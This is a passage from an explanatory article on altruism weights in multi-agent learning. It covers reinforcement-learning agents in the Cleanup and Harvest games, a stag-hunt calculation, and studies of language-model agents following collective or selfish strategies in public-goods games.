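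Bloomfield (2018) studied real companies and found that pay based on revenue was more common in concentrated industries where firms compete in quantities, but only after companies had to disclose executives' pay. This supports the idea that a manager's incentives influence rivals only if the rivals know about them.

### Programs that share a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to repeat the actions that lead to higher rewards. Researchers can give such a program an altruism weight by adding other programs' rewards to its own.

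Many of these studies use two games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, each agent gets a reward of 1 for every apple it picks. Apples grow only if a nearby river is clean, but cleaning earns nothing and takes time away from picking. In Harvest, apples grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick too quickly destroy the supply.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in both games and gave both agents the same objective:

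(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. A lower ρ gives more importance to whichever agent has the lower reward. The number α measures selfishness, so a lower α means more altruism. If the two agents have equal rewards, the altruism weight is (1 − α)/α.

| Objective of both agents | Total reward per step, Cleanup | Total reward per step, Harvest |
|---|---|---|
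| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Average of both rewards (r = 1) | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Own reward, with a penalty for inequality | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| The formula above with α = 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The Cleanup figures are averages over ten runs of a harder version, in which half of all cleaning attempts fail. The Harvest figures come from a single random starting point, so they are less reliable. An α of 0.3 corresponds to a weight of 2.33, well beyond impartiality. The same agents also had a preference for fairness, so the table doesn't show the effect of altruism alone.

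Wei and colleagues also varied α in Cleanup while holding ρ at 0.6. Lowering α made the agents more altruistic, and they cleaned more. At the lowest values, however, the rewards and the cleaning were divided much less evenly. Wei and colleagues report this as a loss of equality, not as a fall in total reward. In Harvest, performance got worse during training when α was high, that is, when the agents were too selfish.

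The impartial agents' result is more puzzling. Both agents aimed to maximise W in Cleanup, but they reached only 0.18, while agents with a different objective reached 0.31. In all ten runs, one impartial agent cleaned and the other picked apples. With the formula, both agents cleaned in nine out of ten runs.

### An equilibrium or a failure to learn?

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* reports a larger gap among seven agents in Cleanup. When every agent maximised the total number of apples, the group picked about 40 per game. Only two agents learned to pick apples, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. When every agent instead maximised the sum of the logarithms of all seven agents' expected rewards, which gives more weight to agents with low rewards, the group picked about 120.

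The paper then varies the weight that all seven agents put on the others' logarithmic rewards. With the main learning method, groups with a weight of 0.7 picked the most apples, groups with a weight of 0.2 picked fewer, and groups with a weight of 1 picked the fewest. Raising everyone's altruism equally from 0.7 to 1 therefore seems to do harm.

But at a weight of 1, all seven agents have the same objective, so their best outcome by that objective is an equilibrium. The agents that maximised total apples could have tripled their own score by behaving like the other group. They may have been stuck in a worse equilibrium that no agent could improve on by acting alone, like Whiff and Poof when neither pushes the button. Or they may not have reached an equilibrium, because they hadn't found actions that would have served their objective better.

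The paper favours the second kind of explanation. An agent that receives everyone's reward gets much of it regardless of its own actions, so it has trouble learning which actions helped. Suppose that picking apples brings an agent 1 more apple than standing still, and that the harvest of each of the other six agents varies independently by about 2 apples between attempts. The others' harvests add random variation of about 1 to the agent's reward if they have a weight of 0.2, and about 5 if they have a weight of 1. With the higher weight, the agent needs about 25 times as many attempts to be equally confident that picking apples is worthwhile.

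Cleaning is different because most of the benefit goes to others, and an agent that gives others' rewards a low weight barely counts it. So agents might learn best with an intermediate weight, even if full altruism would be better once they had learned everything. Wei and colleagues describe the same problem with noisy rewards in their method.

The paper doesn't test this explanation directly. A direct test could hold six trained agents fixed and train the seventh again for much longer. If the seventh could then raise its own objective, the original behaviour wasn't an equilibrium. The best weight also depended on how the agents learned. It was 0.5 with a second learning method, but those results were too unstable to interpret with confidence.

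### One altruistic learner

Both of these studies changed every agent at once, so they don't show what one altruist does among selfish agents. Older research concerns the *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if the other player cooperates too. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained learners on a weighted sum of their own and others' rewards. According to Wei and colleagues, this made the learners more likely to reach the good equilibrium.

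A calculation shows how one altruistic learner could be enough. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag. Hunting a hare always brings 3, and hunting a stag alone brings 0. Both start by choosing the stag 70% of the time, and each shifts towards the better action at a speed proportional to the difference in expected payoff. A selfish hunter at first expects 2.8 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so two selfish learners drift towards hares and W ends up at 6.

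If one hunter has an altruism weight of 0.5, the stag is worth 4.65 to that hunter and the hare 3.45. The altruist moves quickly towards the stag, while the selfish hunter moves slowly towards the hare. Once the altruist chooses the stag more than 75% of the time, the selfish hunter does better with the stag too, and W rises to 8. The actions are complements, so the selfish learner's response adds to the gain.

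### Language models in mixed groups

Large language models can also play these games on people's behalf, and researchers can instruct a model to be altruistic without retraining it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write "collective" and "selfish" strategies and then turn them into code. For each model, they tested every possible mix of the two kinds of strategy in groups of 4 to 256 players, with 200 random draws for each mix.

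Comparing two mixes of players that differ by one player is close to testing a one-sided change, because nobody rewrites the other players' programs when a new altruist joins. Those programs can still react to how many players cooperated in the previous round. Willis and colleagues found that the models' strategies differed greatly in the total welfare they achieved. They also simulated users who copied the model and attitude of more successful users. In these simulations, larger groups ended up mostly selfish, with low welfare.

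However, an instruction to be "collective" doesn't set an altruism weight, and a model may follow it badly. In one of the games, each player who doesn't contribute keeps 1, and everyone gets 2 more if at least half the group contributes. In a group of four, W is 4 if nobody contributes, 3 if one player does and 10 if two do. A third contributor lowers it to 9. An altruist with a weight of up to 1 who knew what the others would do would never be the only contributor or the third. If a player using a collective strategy contributes in either case, W falls because the player has misjudged what the others will do, even if none of them changes their choice in response.

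*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar six-player game to test whether language models adjust to the stakes and to other players. The study points out that when copies of one model fill every seat, a model that responds to the stakes can look the same as one that follows a fixed rule. It therefore also places one model beside five scripted partners and mixes two models in different proportions. But replacing one model with another changes much more than altruism, so the mixed groups do not isolate altruism's effect.

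Neither study isolates the effect of making one language-model agent more altruistic while the others keep their preferences and choose new strategies in response. Researchers could do that by using the same model for every player, changing only one player's instructions, and comparing total payoffs when the other players can revise their strategies and when they can't.
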